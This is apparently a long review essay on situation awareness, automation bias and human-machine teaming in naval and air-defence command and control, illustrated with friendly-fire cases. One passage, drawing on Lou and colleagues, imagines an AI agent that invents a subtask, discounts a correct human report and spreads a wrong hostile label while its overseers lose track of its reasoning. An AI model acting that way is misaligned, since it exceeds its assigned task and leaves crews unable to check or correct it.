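# Human-machine teaming and situation awareness in networked military command and control

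## Command posts, data networks and situation awareness

Command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces and follows what they do. Most of these people never see the aircraft or ships they deal with, only symbols on a screen. Software assembles the symbols from radars, databases and other units' reports, and a network carries them from one crew or headquarters to another. Researchers in human-machine teaming study how people and such software can share this work, while those in situation awareness (SA) study how well the people doing it understand what is going on. The two subjects belong together because operators rely on the same software to see events and to understand them, and it displays errors in the same way as correct information.

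The U.S. Air Force doctrine publication *Command and Control* (2025) describes the commander's work as a repeating cycle of understanding, visualising, deciding and directing, intended to let the commander decide faster than the opponent. Armed forces automate parts of this cycle mainly to make it faster.

### Three command posts

*Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) describes a warship's combat information centre (CIC) as a dim room packed with screens, where 10 to 20 sailors stand watch at a time. The tactical action officer leads them. *Division Officer Training*, an older U.S. Navy course for junior officers, explains that this officer represents the captain in the use of weapons and usually has the authority to release them. The people seated around the officer have much narrower views. One tracks surface ships on radar,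 another listens for the emissions of foreign radars, another assigns identities to contacts, and a weapons coordinator passes firing orders to the gun and missile teams. They share large displays of numbered symbols and talk constantly. A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that everyone wears a headset, typically with one voice circuit in each ear.

The crew of an air-defence battery is far smaller. Patriot, the U.S. Army's main long-range surface-to-air missile system, has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control van, which a 1987 U.S. Army manual describes as the only manned station in the battery during the air battle. Inside the van, a tactical control officer authorises fire and an enlisted operator launches the missile, according to the Fort Sill Tribune's *MOS 14E* (2019). They see what their own radar has detected, labelled with identities and priorities, and whatever the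 battalion sends them. The battalion's shelter has two consoles and a panel showing the status of every battery. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes one voice circuit between battalion and brigade for settling identities and a separate one for engagements.

An air operations centre is a headquarters with no weapons of its own. The U.S. Air Force's *The Air Operations Center* (2020) lists five divisions: strategy, combat plans, combat operations, intelligence and air mobility. The planners write the air tasking order, which is the schedule of missions, and the combat operations staff monitor the missions and change the order as needed. These staff follow events across a whole theatre but observe almost none of them directly. A ship's crew can point its radar at a doubtful contact again, while a staff officer ashore usually has to ask someone else to check it.

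### One aircraft, from echo to decision

Suppose a Navy fighter is flying back to its carrier at night, at 10,000 feet and 340 knots, while drones and missiles attack the ships around it. (A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that he would at first take a contact at that altitude and speed for an F/A-18.) A cruiser is running the group's air defence.

The cruiser's radar detects the fighter by the pulses it reflects, but the echo may never arrive. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a news account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly beforehand so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had faults. The radar may also receive too many echoes. Sand and weather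 cause clutter, including long streaks that look like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Sailors learn to delete these, and the former destroyer captain feared that a crew used to deleting clutter could one day delete the track of a real missile.

Software joins successive echoes into a track, a running record of one detected object's position, motion and assigned identity. The fighter becomes track 1234, and everything learned about it later is attached to that number. If a drone appears at the same bearing and range but at a lower altitude, the radar system or an operator may swap the two tracks. Two radars may start two tracks for one aircraft. People also mix up track numbers. When USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, there was confusion aboard the ship over whether the airliner was climbing or descending. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether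 transposed track numbers explain that confusion.

The next step is to identify the aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries it electronically and recognises a friendly reply. The U.S. Navy teaches its junior officers that an aircraft which does not answer may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder. The fault can also lie in the ship's own equipment. Gettysburg's IFF failed repeatedly during its cruise, and the sailors on watch at the time of the shootdown did not know that it was not working. Operators therefore look for other evidence, such as speed, emissions or a flight plan, but they can make mistakes with this too. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor aboard Vincennes checked the published flight schedule and missed the airliner, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule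 crossed a time zone. The result of this process is a single label, which on Patriot ranges from "true friend" through "assumed friend" and "unknown" to "hostile". The label preserves a little of the doubt but not the reasons for it.

The cruiser shares the track over a data link, a network on which ships, aircraft and ground units exchange tracks and messages. Link 16, the NATO standard, is a jam-resistant radio network whose members take turns transmitting messages in fixed formats. The fighter also reports its own position over the link, so an outage removes a second proof that it is friendly. Gettysburg lost Link 16 many times in the days and hours before it fired. Even on a working link, when crews disagree about track 1234, one of them can force an identity onto the network, and that identity then applies to everyone on it.

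Ashore, the track enters the common operational picture, a display of forces and events shared by several headquarters or crews. Under a U.S. Air Force manual of December 2020, each component of a joint force builds its own tactical picture, and the joint headquarters combines them. Enlisted track managers in the air operations centre merge, edit and delete tracks, and sort out duplicates, false targets and conflicting identities. According to the manual, such conflicts come from operator error or from systems that do not work together properly. Corrections can introduce new mistakes. If a manager merges the fighter's track with the drone's, one of the two aircraft disappears from the picture. A general who sees a hostile symbol on the wall is seeing a copy of the cruiser's judgement, and the same label on other screens is not independent evidence that the judgement is right.

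Software on the cruiser may rank the tracks by threat and recommend which to engage. It uses the course, speed and identity it receives, so a wrong identity can put the fighter near the top of the list. Even when the data are correct, the rules set by the programmers or the crew may suit missiles but not a jet descending towards the carrier to land.

The captain or the tactical action officer then decides whether to fire. By this point every earlier error looks the same, as a symbol on a display, and the officer may have only seconds to question it. The other people in the room are the last safeguard. U.S. Fleet Forces Command named a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes of the Gettysburg shootdown, and TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard.

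### What it means to be aware of a situation

An accurate display is no guarantee that anyone has understood it. The most widely used account of that understanding comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who divided SA into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, adopt the same three levels for military networks. For the watch team on the cruiser they come down to questions like these:

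- Perception: what are the altitude, speed and IFF reply of track 1234?
- Comprehension: is it attacking the carrier or coming home to it?
- Projection: where will it be in a minute, and will there still be time to act if it turns out to be a missile?

A person can achieve one level of situation awareness (SA) without the next. A sailor may read a fighter's altitude and speed correctly but still mistake it for a cruise missile, an error that better sensors will not correct. Another may know that the fighter is friendly but fail to foresee that it will cross the line of fire. Accounts also differ on who or what has SA. The Navy's investigators found that Gettysburg's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain it, which treats SA as something that an individual has and others can help restore. Theorists of distributed SA instead attribute it to the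 whole system of people and machines.

### Tools and teammates

Human-machine teaming is an arrangement in which people and software divide and coordinate a task, each depending on the other's output. Threat-ranking software, for example, keeps running when no one is watching it. Its list changes when an operator relabels track 1234, and the operator's next move depends on the list, so each has to take account of what the other has done. A grease pencil on a plotting board is only a tool, because it just leaves a mark where the sailor puts it. Much decision support (software that filters, labels, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person) falls between a tool and a teammate.

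Researchers disagree about whether software can be a teammate. Those who favour the word argue that a crew needs any partner, human or software, to be predictable, make clear what it is doing and accept redirection. Those who object reply that software has no stake in the outcome and cannot answer for a mistake, and that calling it a teammate encourages operators to credit it with an understanding it may lack. Military practice supports the objectors at least on responsibility, since the Navy held Gettysburg's captain responsible despite the faulty equipment.

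Cummings and colleagues use a more modest term, human supervisory control, in which a person intermittently gives commands to a computer and receives feedback from it while the computer runs the process. This is closer to the relationship between a boss and a subordinate than to a partnership. NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), which reports on a workshop at the alliance's C2 centre, keeps "true teaming" as a goal and lists cultural adaptation, knowledge of the systems, trust and training as requirements. These are the participants' views, not measurements. The disagreement matters because it leads to different products. A designer who wants a teammate will build software that interrupts and makes suggestions, while one who wants a good tool will build software that stays quiet and is easy to inspect. Experimenters can compare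 the two designs without deciding whether the software is a teammate or a tool.

### What software can take over

The word "automated" is too coarse to describe any of these systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each of which designers can automate a little or a lot. The model applies to track 1234 as follows.

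| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | An operator directs the radar search and notes each contact | The radar schedules its own search and starts tracks |
| Analysing it | The display shows speed, altitude and IFF reply, and the operator judges | Software fuses the reports and labels the track |
| Choosing an action | Software lists the weapons in range | Software selects one engagement and shows no other |
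| Acting | The operator fires on an order | The system fires unless somebody stops it |

Information automation acquires and analyses data (gathering, sorting or integrating it) without recommending anything. Decision automation recommends or selects an action. The two fail differently. If a fusion program misplaces the fighter, an operator who still has the raw radar and IFF data has some chance of noticing. If a program recommends firing at it, the operator may accept the recommendation instead of checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. The boundary is less clear in practice than in the model, because "hostile" is formally information but is close to an instruction for a crew under attack.

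Patriot shows how designers can change one function without changing the others. Cummings and colleagues describe a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator has about 15 seconds to veto it. The radar and the labels can be identical in both. The two modes are at levels 5 and 6 on the ten-point scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, where 1 leaves everything to the human and 10 leaves everything to the computer. Yet if the operator does not respond, the system launches a missile only in the automatic mode.

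Anyone who designs a command display has to balance the operator's workload against the detail the operator needs. Cummings and colleagues report preliminary results from military personnel who used two displays for matching missiles to missions. One filtered the data lightly, and users found the workload excessive. The other presented a graphical summary and ran a search that narrowed the options, but users felt that it left out detail they needed to understand the problem fully. This is a small result and rests on users' opinions.

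### From network-centric warfare to all-domain command

The shared picture became a military programme in its own right in the late 1990s, when American officers began to promote network-centric warfare. They believed well-connected forces would outfight larger ones because they would have better information, particularly shared SA, the part of the situation that several team members need and understand in the same way. Cummings and colleagues recognised early that a network that brings each operator more sources also brings more to read. They expected the heaviest burden to fall on information analysis, where software has to combine the sources before a person can use them. They cite an experiment in which operators supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Performance and SA were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, even though the operators steered none of them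 by hand.

Joint all-domain C2, the American effort of the 2020s, extends the same idea to sensors and weapons of every service, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It must also allow for enemy attacks on the network. The Air Force's 2025 doctrine allows commanders to delegate control to lower headquarters, down to a single wing, when communications fail or a large centre becomes a target, although running operations through the central air operations centre remains the preferred method. A wing has fewer people than a theatre headquarters to plan operations and keep tracks accurate, so delegation probably increases the demand for software that does some of that work.

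AI tools now serve all-domain C2 in three main ways. Fusion tools compare reports from radars, satellites, drones and intercepted signals and suggest which ones concern the same object. This is information automation, and it grew out of the track manager's job. Target-nomination tools search imagery and other data for objects of military interest and present candidates to a human reviewer. They fall between information and decision automation, because a list of candidates directs the reviewer's attention to some objects and away from others. Other tools, some built on large language models, generate courses of action, which are proposed sequences of military actions to achieve the commander's aim. The Air Force has tried such generators with serving battle managers in its DASH experiments. This is clearly decision automation, and it shifts the staff's work from writing plans to checking them.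 An officer who receives ten plans within a minute still has to check whether the tankers in each can reach the fighters they are supposed to refuel.

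## Theories of how awareness is spread across a networked team

Endsley's three levels describe one person's understanding. A warship's watch team has many members, and other crews on the network see parts of the same events. Researchers disagree about what it means for such a group to be aware of something. Endsley extended her model from individuals to teams. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues attribute awareness to people and equipment together. Nancy Cooke and Jamie Gorman look for it in the way team members interact.

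Track 1234, the fighter returning to its carrier, shows how these accounts differ. Suppose the cruiser and a nearby destroyer, either of which could shoot the fighter down, both display it as hostile. The carrier's air controller tells the cruiser by radio that the aircraft is friendly, and an operator on the cruiser corrects the label. Link 16 is down, so the destroyer still displays the aircraft as hostile.

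### What each member has to know

Endsley defines team SA as the degree to which every member has the SA that his or her responsibilities require, and shared SA as the degree to which members have the same SA on the requirements they have in common. *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) builds on both definitions, which can be applied only after someone has listed who needs to know what. The tactical action officers of both ships need to know what track 1234 is, because either could order a launch, but a sonar operator listening for submarines does not. Because the destroyer has the wrong label for the track, the group falls short on both team SA and shared SA, even though the cruiser's label is correct. The destroyer's officer will probably also misjudge what the aircraft will do next, since each level of SA builds on the one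 below.

Jones and Endsley distinguish five possible results when two members answer the same question about a situation: both are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, both are wrong in different ways, or both are wrong in the same way. They call the last of these inaccurate but shared SA, and the two ships were in that state while both displayed a hostile aircraft. The correction made the group more accurate but left it with less in common, so anyone who measured only agreement would record it as a setback. Saner and colleagues avoid this by counting SA as shared only if it is also accurate. Their rule suits air defence better. Two ships that agree on a wrong identity are more dangerous than two that disagree, because a disagreement gives somebody a reason to ask.

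Saner and colleagues also treat accuracy as a matter of degree. An officer who misses two of the seven facts that matter in a situation and adds two false ones still reports seven facts, and so might look fully informed.

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes shared mental models as the main mechanism that keeps members aligned in this account. These are shared expectations about tasks, roles and equipment, which people acquire by training and working together. An operator on the cruiser who knows that the destroyer relies on Link 16 and that the link is down will pass on the correction by voice before anyone asks for it.

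### Awareness held by people and equipment

*Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) begins with the example of a fire. A firefighter's handheld gas analyser shows that toxic fumes have passed a threshold. The firefighter reads it, decides that the building is dangerous and pauses in the doorway. The incident commander, who has not seen the meter or been told anything, sees the pause, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back. The analyser, the firefighter and the commander each hold different information about the situation, and the crew gets out because that information fits together.

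Stanton and colleagues developed distributed SA from cases like this, defining it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". People and equipment both hold it. How much members' views overlap depends on their goals, and one member can compensate when another's awareness deteriorates. In later work they called each exchange of information a transaction, which can take place between two people, a person and a machine, or two machines. Whoever receives the information fits it to their own purpose. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, give the example of two airline pilots who hear the same instruction from air traffic control. One has to fly the aircraft and the other has to monitor it, so they take different information from the instruction.

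An analyst applying this account to track 1234 would follow the correction from one holder to the next. The controller's radio call reached the cruiser, and the operator entered the new identity in the cruiser's computer. The transaction between the two ships' computers then failed, and the destroyer's officer could not see that it had failed. Whether the fighter is in danger depends on who else is involved. If the crew of a radar aircraft heard the controller, they might warn the destroyer, and the group would then be safe even though one ship's display was wrong. Stanton and colleagues also suggest that members need "meta-SA", or knowledge of what others know. For example, a destroyer officer who knows that the carrier's controller has the flight schedule knows whom to call.

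### A propositional network

Stanton and colleagues represent distributed SA as a propositional network, a diagram in which labelled links join pieces of knowledge. They tried the method on the operations room of a Type 23 frigate, using simulators at the Royal Navy's training establishment HMS Dryad. An observer sat behind one of the officers and listened to the radio traffic through the console. The researchers then questioned an expert about the decisions in each scenario, asking for instance what information was available and whether any of it seemed unreliable. They reduced the answers to their main content words, which they call knowledge objects. When the expert said that the plan depended on the nature of the threat, the intelligence available and the climatic conditions, they recorded "threat", "intelligence" and "weather". Finally they joined the objects with simple relations such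 as "has", "is", "knows" and "causes".

A small network for the returning fighter might consist of these statements:

- track 1234 has an identity
- an IFF reply supports the identity
- the carrier's flight schedule supports the identity
- the data link carries the identity
- the identity determines the threat
- the threat justifies an engagement

In a diagram, "identity" would sit in the middle, with lines running to it from the track, the IFF reply, the schedule, the data link and the threat. Another line would run from "threat" to "engagement". The analyst then colours the objects that each crew is using at a given moment. The cruiser's crew is using the flight schedule because of the controller's call. The destroyer's crew is using neither the schedule nor the data link, and is judging the threat from an old identity.

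Stanton and colleagues treat an object with five or more links as central, so "identity" would count as central. Their network for the frigate's air, surface and submarine tasks had 64 objects, of which 12 were central, including threat, intent, range and radar. Ten of the 12 were active while the crew engaged targets, but only five while it identified them. Stanton and colleagues suspected that workload and uncertainty rise with the number of active objects, but left this for later research.

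Such a network is good at showing which information a task depends on and where it has to travel, but less good at showing mistakes. One crew believes the aircraft is friendly and the other believes it is hostile, but both are using "identity", so the same object would be coloured in for both ships. An analyst can solve this by writing fuller statements, such as "track 1234 is friendly", and checking each against the facts. The frigate network used general categories instead. It was also meant to represent the ideal collection of knowledge for a mission, so anyone who wants to score a crew's awareness with it has to account for the difference between that ideal and what the crew knew on the day.

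### Same screen, different understanding

When Link 16 recovers, both ships will display track 1234 as friendly, but their crews will still understand it differently. The air controller sees a jet that is due to land and may be short of fuel. A missile operator sees an approaching object that can now be ignored. An officer who has just spent two minutes preparing to shoot at it may suspect that the new label is wrong. Stanton, Salmon and Walker attribute such differences to people's goals, roles, tasks and experience, which a shared display cannot make the same. Salmon (2008) argues in *Distributed Situation Awareness* that distance makes this worse, because the members of a dispersed team often have different levels of experience as well as different jobs.

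Distributed SA theorists conclude that a team needs compatible knowledge, meaning that each member's understanding differs from the others' but lets them work together. If everyone had to know the same things, a missile operator would have to keep up with the fuel state of every returning jet and would have less attention left for missiles. Stanton and colleagues warned in 2006 that a team whose members all tried to share their separate views might end up confused or misled. On the frigate, most information passed through two people, the principal warfare officer and the anti-air warfare officer, and everyone else in the room worked with much less.

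Team members sometimes need identical information, however, not just compatible information. When two ships can fire at the same aircraft, the officers who control the missiles must agree on whether it is friendly or hostile, and they must know that they agree. This is very close to what Endsley means by a shared requirement. Designers therefore need to decide which few items must be identical for which people, and providing a large common picture does not settle this.

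### Awareness as something a team does

Cooke and Gorman object to a premise shared by the other two accounts, that awareness is knowledge that somebody or something holds. In *Interactive team cognition*, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues argue that a team's thinking is an activity that cannot be separated from its context and should be studied at the level of the team. In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, Gorman, Cooke and Winner apply this idea to military networks with dozens to thousands of participants, where no one could list everything that everyone knows. They define team SA as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions".

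On Cooke and Gorman's account, whether the two ships are aware of the situation depends on what the crews do about their conflicting labels. Suppose the destroyer announces on a voice circuit that it is about to engage track 1234, the cruiser objects at once, and the destroyer holds fire. The team has noticed a change and adjusted to it, even though one ship was wrong until then. Now suppose that both labels are correct but the crews never compare their pictures. The two officers would answer questions about the situation perfectly, but the next error would go unnoticed. Their account focuses on exchanges such as the unheeded calls to cease fire at the Gettysburg shootdown.

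Its weakness is that good interaction does not guarantee a correct result. Two crews who both wrongly believe that the fighter is hostile can coordinate smoothly in shooting it down. Someone still has to ask what the aircraft is, and Endsley's approach is more useful for that question.

All three accounts imply that the fighter is in danger, so the case cannot show which is right. They differ mainly in what they would lead investigators to do. A follower of Endsley would ask both officers for the aircraft's identity, a distributed SA analyst would trace the lost message, and Cooke and Gorman would want to cut the link in an exercise and watch how the crews recover. A stricter test would compare displays built for shared SA with displays built for distributed SA, which Salmon's thesis listed as future research.

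### The 2015 dispute

Endsley answered her critics in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). They had described her model as linear, static and concerned only with what is in people's heads. She concluded that they had misunderstood it, and pointed out that it includes a feedback loop through which people act on their surroundings and gather new information. She also rejected the idea that equipment can be aware. A person may gain SA from a display, but the display itself has none. If awareness belonged to the whole system, she argued, it would be enough for the information to exist somewhere in it. The correct identity of track 1234 exists in the cruiser's computer, but is of no use there to the officer on the destroyer. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed with her about the fallacies and strongly endorsed the concept for practical work.

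Stanton, Salmon and Walker replied the same year. In their later review, Stanton and colleagues again argue that models of individual SA assume a stable task and a fixed standard of correctness, and that team models built on them treat shared SA as identical SA. They use the loss of Air France flight 447 to show why equipment belongs in the analysis. The aircraft's systems no longer had the correct airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not understand why. An investigator who started with the pilots' understanding would have missed the beginning of the problem. They still conclude that no single theory is best. Endsley's suits scripted work, such as a pilot's pre-flight checks, while theirs suits large systems in which the situation and the standard of success keep changing.

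Each side attacked a weaker version of the other's position. Endsley's definition of shared SA covers only the requirements that members have in common, so she does not claim that team members should all think alike. Distributed SA requires information to reach those who need it in a usable form, not just to exist somewhere. Endsley is right that a radar is not aware in the ordinary sense. Stanton and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2006, when they wrote that equipment has awareness at least in the sense of holding relevant information. Whether holding information counts as awareness makes little difference to the design of a warship.

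The disagreement about standards of correctness matters more. Whether track 1234 is a Navy fighter doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so an examiner can mark an answer right or wrong. Answers about a foreign patrol boat's intentions are harder to mark, and even its captain may not have decided what to do. Endsley's method of comparing people's answers with the truth works best for questions whose answers can be checked.

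### From networking to mission results

In the network-centric argument, which David Alberts, John Garstka and Richard Hayes developed around 2000, better networks lead a force to share more information, and this sharing produces shared SA. Units with shared SA can then coordinate themselves and act faster, and so achieve better mission results.

Engineers can check a network's effect on information sharing by counting messages. A working network will usually carry more messages, but not necessarily better ones. When a crew forces a wrong identity onto Link 16, the common picture becomes more consistent but less accurate.

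Armed forces assumed that people who shared information would develop shared SA, but this assumption had little support when they began to rely on it. In 2000, CNA, a research organisation that works for the U.S. Navy, examined the belief that networked staffs would quickly develop shared SA and the assertion that they would work as well apart as in one room. CNA's *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness* found little evidence about how working apart affects shared SA and no generally accepted, objective way to measure it, but suggested that measures tailored to particular situations might be possible.

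Later studies have cast doubt on the assumption. *Battle Command Teams' Workload* describes an experiment with command teams for the Future Combat System, a networked force that the U.S. Army was then planning. The teams failed to develop and improve shared mental models of the situation, and agreement was closest at the least experienced command level. The result shows that a network was not sufficient, but not that the network was at fault, because the experimenters could not tell whether the cause was doctrine, training, organisation or the software.

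Saner and colleagues studied 17 trainees, most of them serving in the armed forces, at a U.S. school for rescuing captured or missing personnel. The trainees took part in five simulated rescues that a central joint team coordinated. Shared SA was better the further people were from this hub, the opposite of what the researchers expected and of what the network-centric argument implies. One possible explanation is that those near the hub had to follow more of the operation and so had more to disagree about. The group was small and came from a single course.

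The last step, that shared SA improves mission results, is also an assumption. Two ships that both believe the fighter is hostile may act very fast, whether or not they are right. Stanton, Salmon and Walker accept that people can perform well with poor SA and badly with good SA, although they cite studies in which distributed SA was correlated with success. Trials of fighters with and without Link 16 bear on the chain as a whole, and team experiments have examined the effects of sharing information. But a good result in either would not show that shared SA was the reason, since a pilot may simply have received a useful fact sooner.

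### When software sets its own subtasks

These theories date from a time when software did what its designers specified. Lou and colleagues ask what happens to team SA when one teammate is an AI agent that plans, sets intermediate goals and revises them as it works. They think Endsley's three levels still identify what people need to know, but that there is more to know at each level. A person has to notice when the agent changes its plan, understand how it has divided the task, and foresee what it will try next. One requirement is what they call "projection congruence", the degree to which the person and the agent expect similar futures and give competing objectives similar weight.

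Lou and colleagues are more doubtful that teammates who keep exchanging information will gradually come to agree. An agent may revise its plan faster than a person can follow. Its early choices limit later ones, so a small misunderstanding can grow, and each intermediate result may look reasonable enough that nobody objects. If the agent's objectives change, an earlier correction may no longer apply. They use the term "oversight decoupling" for cases where a person and an agent agree about the state of the task, but the person has lost track of how the agent is making its decisions.

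An agent assigned to keep the task group's tracks consistent might find that the cruiser and the destroyer disagree about track 1234 and set itself the subtask of resolving the conflict. If it rates radar data as more reliable than a spoken report, it could give the controller's call little weight and restore the hostile label on both ships' displays. Every screen would then agree, and the officers would know what the agent had concluded but not that it had discounted the one report that was right. Lou and colleagues would have the agent display its subgoals, its trade-offs and its reasons for changing plan, and would require a person's approval before it extends its task, does something irreversible or delegates work to other software. In air defence, the crew may not have time for such approvals.

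Their paper is an argument without data. It comes from business research and considers one person working with one agent, so applying it to several ships and many programs is a guess. Distributed SA can easily include such agents because it already treats equipment as holding awareness, and Stanton, Salmon and Walker named the exchange of awareness with AI as a question for future research. Such agents are harder to show in their network diagrams, because an expert interviewed after the event cannot describe a subtask that an agent invented and finished in half a second. An analyst would have to reconstruct that part of the network from the agent's logs.

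## Theories of why operators rely too much or too little on automated displays

Theories of shared and distributed SA explain how a correction might fail to reach the destroyer, but much less about what its officer does with a label that does arrive. The officer may accept it, check it or ignore it. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied why people working with automation so often make this choice badly. They began with factories and cockpits, and the U.S. Army and others later applied their ideas to air defence.

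### Complacency, automation bias, lost awareness and disuse

Suppose the cruiser's identification software labels nearly every track correctly, and after some weeks its operator stops comparing the labels with the IFF replies. This is complacency, which means insufficient monitoring of an automated system because the operator assumes that it is working. If the software makes no mistakes, a complacent operator and a careful one get the same results, and an observer could tell them apart only by watching where they looked.

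Automation bias occurs when a person bases a decision on an automated cue instead of checking it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the two kinds of error that it usually causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, an officer fires at an aircraft because the software has labelled it hostile, although its speed and the flight schedule both suggest a returning friendly fighter. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid gave no alert. For example, an officer overlooks an incoming missile that the software has missed, although it is visible on the radar.

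Operators can also lose awareness because they are out of the loop: software now does the work through which they used to learn about the situation. A sailor who plots aircraft by hand tends to remember where they are, while one who watches software plot them may not, even when trying to pay attention. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, lists three causes: lapses of vigilance and misplaced trust, changes in the feedback that operators receive, and the switch from active to passive processing. More diligence would help only with the first, since even a vigilant operator cannot check raw radar returns, for example, if a designer has removed them from the console.

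Disuse is the opposite fault, in which people ignore or switch off an aid that would have helped them. For example, a crew might delete a real missile's track as clutter. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) contrasts disuse with misuse, or over-reliance, and notes that false alarms often cause disuse. Trust recovers slowly after an aid fails, according to research reviewed for the U.S. Army in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). Pride in a skill can also lead to disuse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

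Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. If a designer makes a missile alarm more sensitive, crews will miss fewer attacks but hear more false alarms, and they may start to ignore it.

### An explanation based on attention

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects. Their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that the two overlap and that both depend on how people divide their attention. Their model has four steps:

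1. An operator has some readiness to monitor the aid loosely, which Parasuraman and Manzey call "complacency potential". It depends on the aid (how reliable and consistent it is, and how much of the task it does) and on the person (trust in the aid, self-confidence and attitude to technology).
2. Other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Someone with a high complacency potential then takes attention away from the automated task first.
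3. The operator looks at less of the underlying information, or looks at it without taking it in, and so loses awareness of what the aid is doing.
4. If the aid is right, nothing happens, and the operator learns that checking was unnecessary. If it is wrong, the operator makes an error of omission or commission. An operator who discovers the error will probably trust the aid less and watch it more closely.

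With a reliable aid, the fourth step nearly always ends well, which constantly encourages the operator to check less. This may explain the review's most discouraging findings. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. When operators practice with an aid that works, they can repeatedly skip checks without harm. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. A second officer watching the same label may therefore add little protection.

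The second step matters most to a warship, because its crew is busiest when a wrong label is most dangerous. The evidence for this step is mixed, and is strongest for people who have to monitor an aid while doing a manual task. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of doctors' software, people made errors of both kinds, but more complex tasks and interruptions did not increase them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on medical image analysis, cites one study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. The model allows for so many influences that it can explain either result afterwards, so it helps an investigator decide what to examine more than it helps predict what a particular crew will do.

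### Why the rare failure is the hardest to catch

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. In her account, a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She argued that people are badly suited to both.

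Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for another reason as well. The owners installed the computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

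An operator who takes over from automation needs to know what has been happening and needs skills that fade without use. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An air-defence officer who takes over from failed software may have less than a minute. The software can also hide the start of a problem by compensating for it. For example, when a radar loses an aircraft, tracking software may keep moving the aircraft's symbol along the predicted path for a while, so an inattentive operator sees nothing unusual. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. She also concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

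Hawley and colleagues explicitly treated air defence as a kind of process control and found the same problems there. They added that automation also makes crew members talk to each other less often, so their ability to coordinate may have decayed by the time they need it. They repeated Bainbridge's worry that the first supervisors of an automated system rely on skills that they learned through years of manual work and that their successors will never acquire.

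*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) puts the argument in general form as the "automation conundrum": as designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. A more reliable aid can still leave fewer mistakes uncorrected. If an aid mislabels one track in 20 and the operator catches half of the mistakes, one track in 40 stays wrong. If a better aid mislabels one in 200 and the operator, who now hardly checks, catches only a tenth of the mistakes, about one track in 222 stays wrong, even though any given mistake is almost twice as likely to go uncorrected. However, the remaining mistakes may be concentrated in unusual conditions, which an opponent will try to create, so a figure from peacetime patrols may greatly overstate how well the aid will do in battle.

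Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, added five ironies that concern machine learning. The first was that AI was still not very intelligent. She based it on the chatbots of early 2023, and later models have overtaken it. The other four do not depend on AI being weak, and she expected them to get worse as it improves:

- People find it harder to understand software that learns and changes. An operator may know that the identification software confuses drones with low-flying jets, but not that last week's update removed this fault and introduced another.
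- People become worse at compensating for the software's weaknesses. They normally watch more closely when they feel unsure of the situation, but a capable aid makes them feel sure. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their SA, while 45% reported more complacency.
- The software's biases are hidden, and they affect the user's own judgement. People tend to start from its recommendation and then look for evidence that supports or contradicts it.
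- Fluent language conceals the signs by which people usually judge information, such as its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it. A written summary that mentions "a hostile aircraft north of the carrier" gives a staff officer even less to question than a symbol on a screen.

### What a "hostile" label is worth

People also rely too much on automated aids because they often misjudge what a label means, even when they know exactly how accurate the aid is. This error is unrelated to attention.

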